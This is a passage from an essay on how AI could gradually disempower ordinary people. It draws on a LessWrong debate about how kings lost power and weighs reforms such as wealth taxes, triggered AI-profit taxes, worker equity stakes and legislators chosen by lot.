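A debate on the online forum LessWrong about how kings lost their power raised the same issue. It began when Tom Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI might disempower most people but probably not the owners and officials at the top. He asked why presidents and chief executives would let themselves lose control if AI systems obeyed their owners. Jan Kulveit replied that people can keep formal authority while losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or what happens to the money.

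Another participant objected that kings didn't gradually become irrelevant. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, the American colonies fought their way out of British rule, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. This account fits the history better, and it weakens the idea that owners would lose power to AI through a series of painless steps. But it offers ordinary people little reassurance, because kings gave way when large numbers of people could fight them and their own soldiers might not obey. A ruler with a reliable automated army would have less to fear from an uprising or a mutiny.

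Persuasion may have played a part too. The same participant noted that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, because nobody on their own side was as witty. The participant added that some elites sincerely came to believe in sharing power. AI could produce any number of witty defenses of privilege. It could also make good arguments for democracy available to everyone, and the participant suspected that these arguments would win if people found them more appealing. That would require the companies that control what people read not to favor either side.

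Davidson's more practical objection is that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it develops, because a slow problem gives them time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help. He is probably right that detailed plans made now will look naive later. But the people who need to respond would be losing their bargaining power while they waited.

### Slow reform and fast fortunes

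In *The Intelligence Curse*, his solo version of the argument, Drago expects the outcome to be settled one to five years after AI that can do most work better and more cheaply than people becomes widely available. He thought such AI was 1 to 20 years away, which gives reformers 2 to 25 years. He doesn't derive the one-to-five-year figure, so it is best read as a guess by someone who thinks institutions will give way quickly. The income tax and railroad regulation took more than 25 years, and the other main economic reforms would have arrived in time only if the AI came late.

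Delay can make reform much harder. If the wealth of the richest 1% of Americans grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, after twenty years they would have three times as much wealth as the rest of the country combined. AI may well spread more slowly than Drago expects, as Brian Albrecht argues, and workers would then keep some leverage for longer. But strikes and wars produced the fastest Progressive reforms, which suggests that losing leverage would slow reform as well as weaken it.

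Settling legal questions early could save the most time. Supreme Court rulings delayed the Progressive economic reforms, above all the income tax, for years. It is still unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal tax on wealth. A modest tax on very large fortunes would bring a test case long before anyone needed the revenue. The Court might strike it down, however, and reformers would then need a constitutional amendment, as they did for the income tax.

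Congress could also pass laws with automatic triggers, such as a tax on AI profits that starts low and rises if workers' share of national income, now about 60%, falls below 50%. Companies have less reason to fight a higher rate they may never pay, and defending an existing law is easier than passing a new one. *Position* argues more generally that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. A later Congress could still repeal the tax, and companies would dispute how to measure the workers' share.

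Workers could follow the dockworkers' example and bargain for lasting claims on the new technology, such as shares in their companies, while strikes can still hurt employers. AI company employees have unusual leverage for now because there are few of them and their skills are scarce. States can also act faster than Congress, as California did on advanced AI, unless Congress takes that power away.

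Carvalho suggests changes that would make power harder to buy. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy one person controls, as well as each company's market share. By his calculation, an investor could control businesses worth $300 billion with a stake of about $90 billion, by buying 51% of a large company that buys 51% of others, which then do the same. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These legislators would owe nothing to donors and couldn't lose a primary to a billionaire's candidate. Many would lack experience, and lobbyists could still flatter, mislead or bribe them. But choosing legislators by lot doesn't depend on anyone needing people's labour, and a legislature could try it on a small scale while voters still have enough leverage to demand it.
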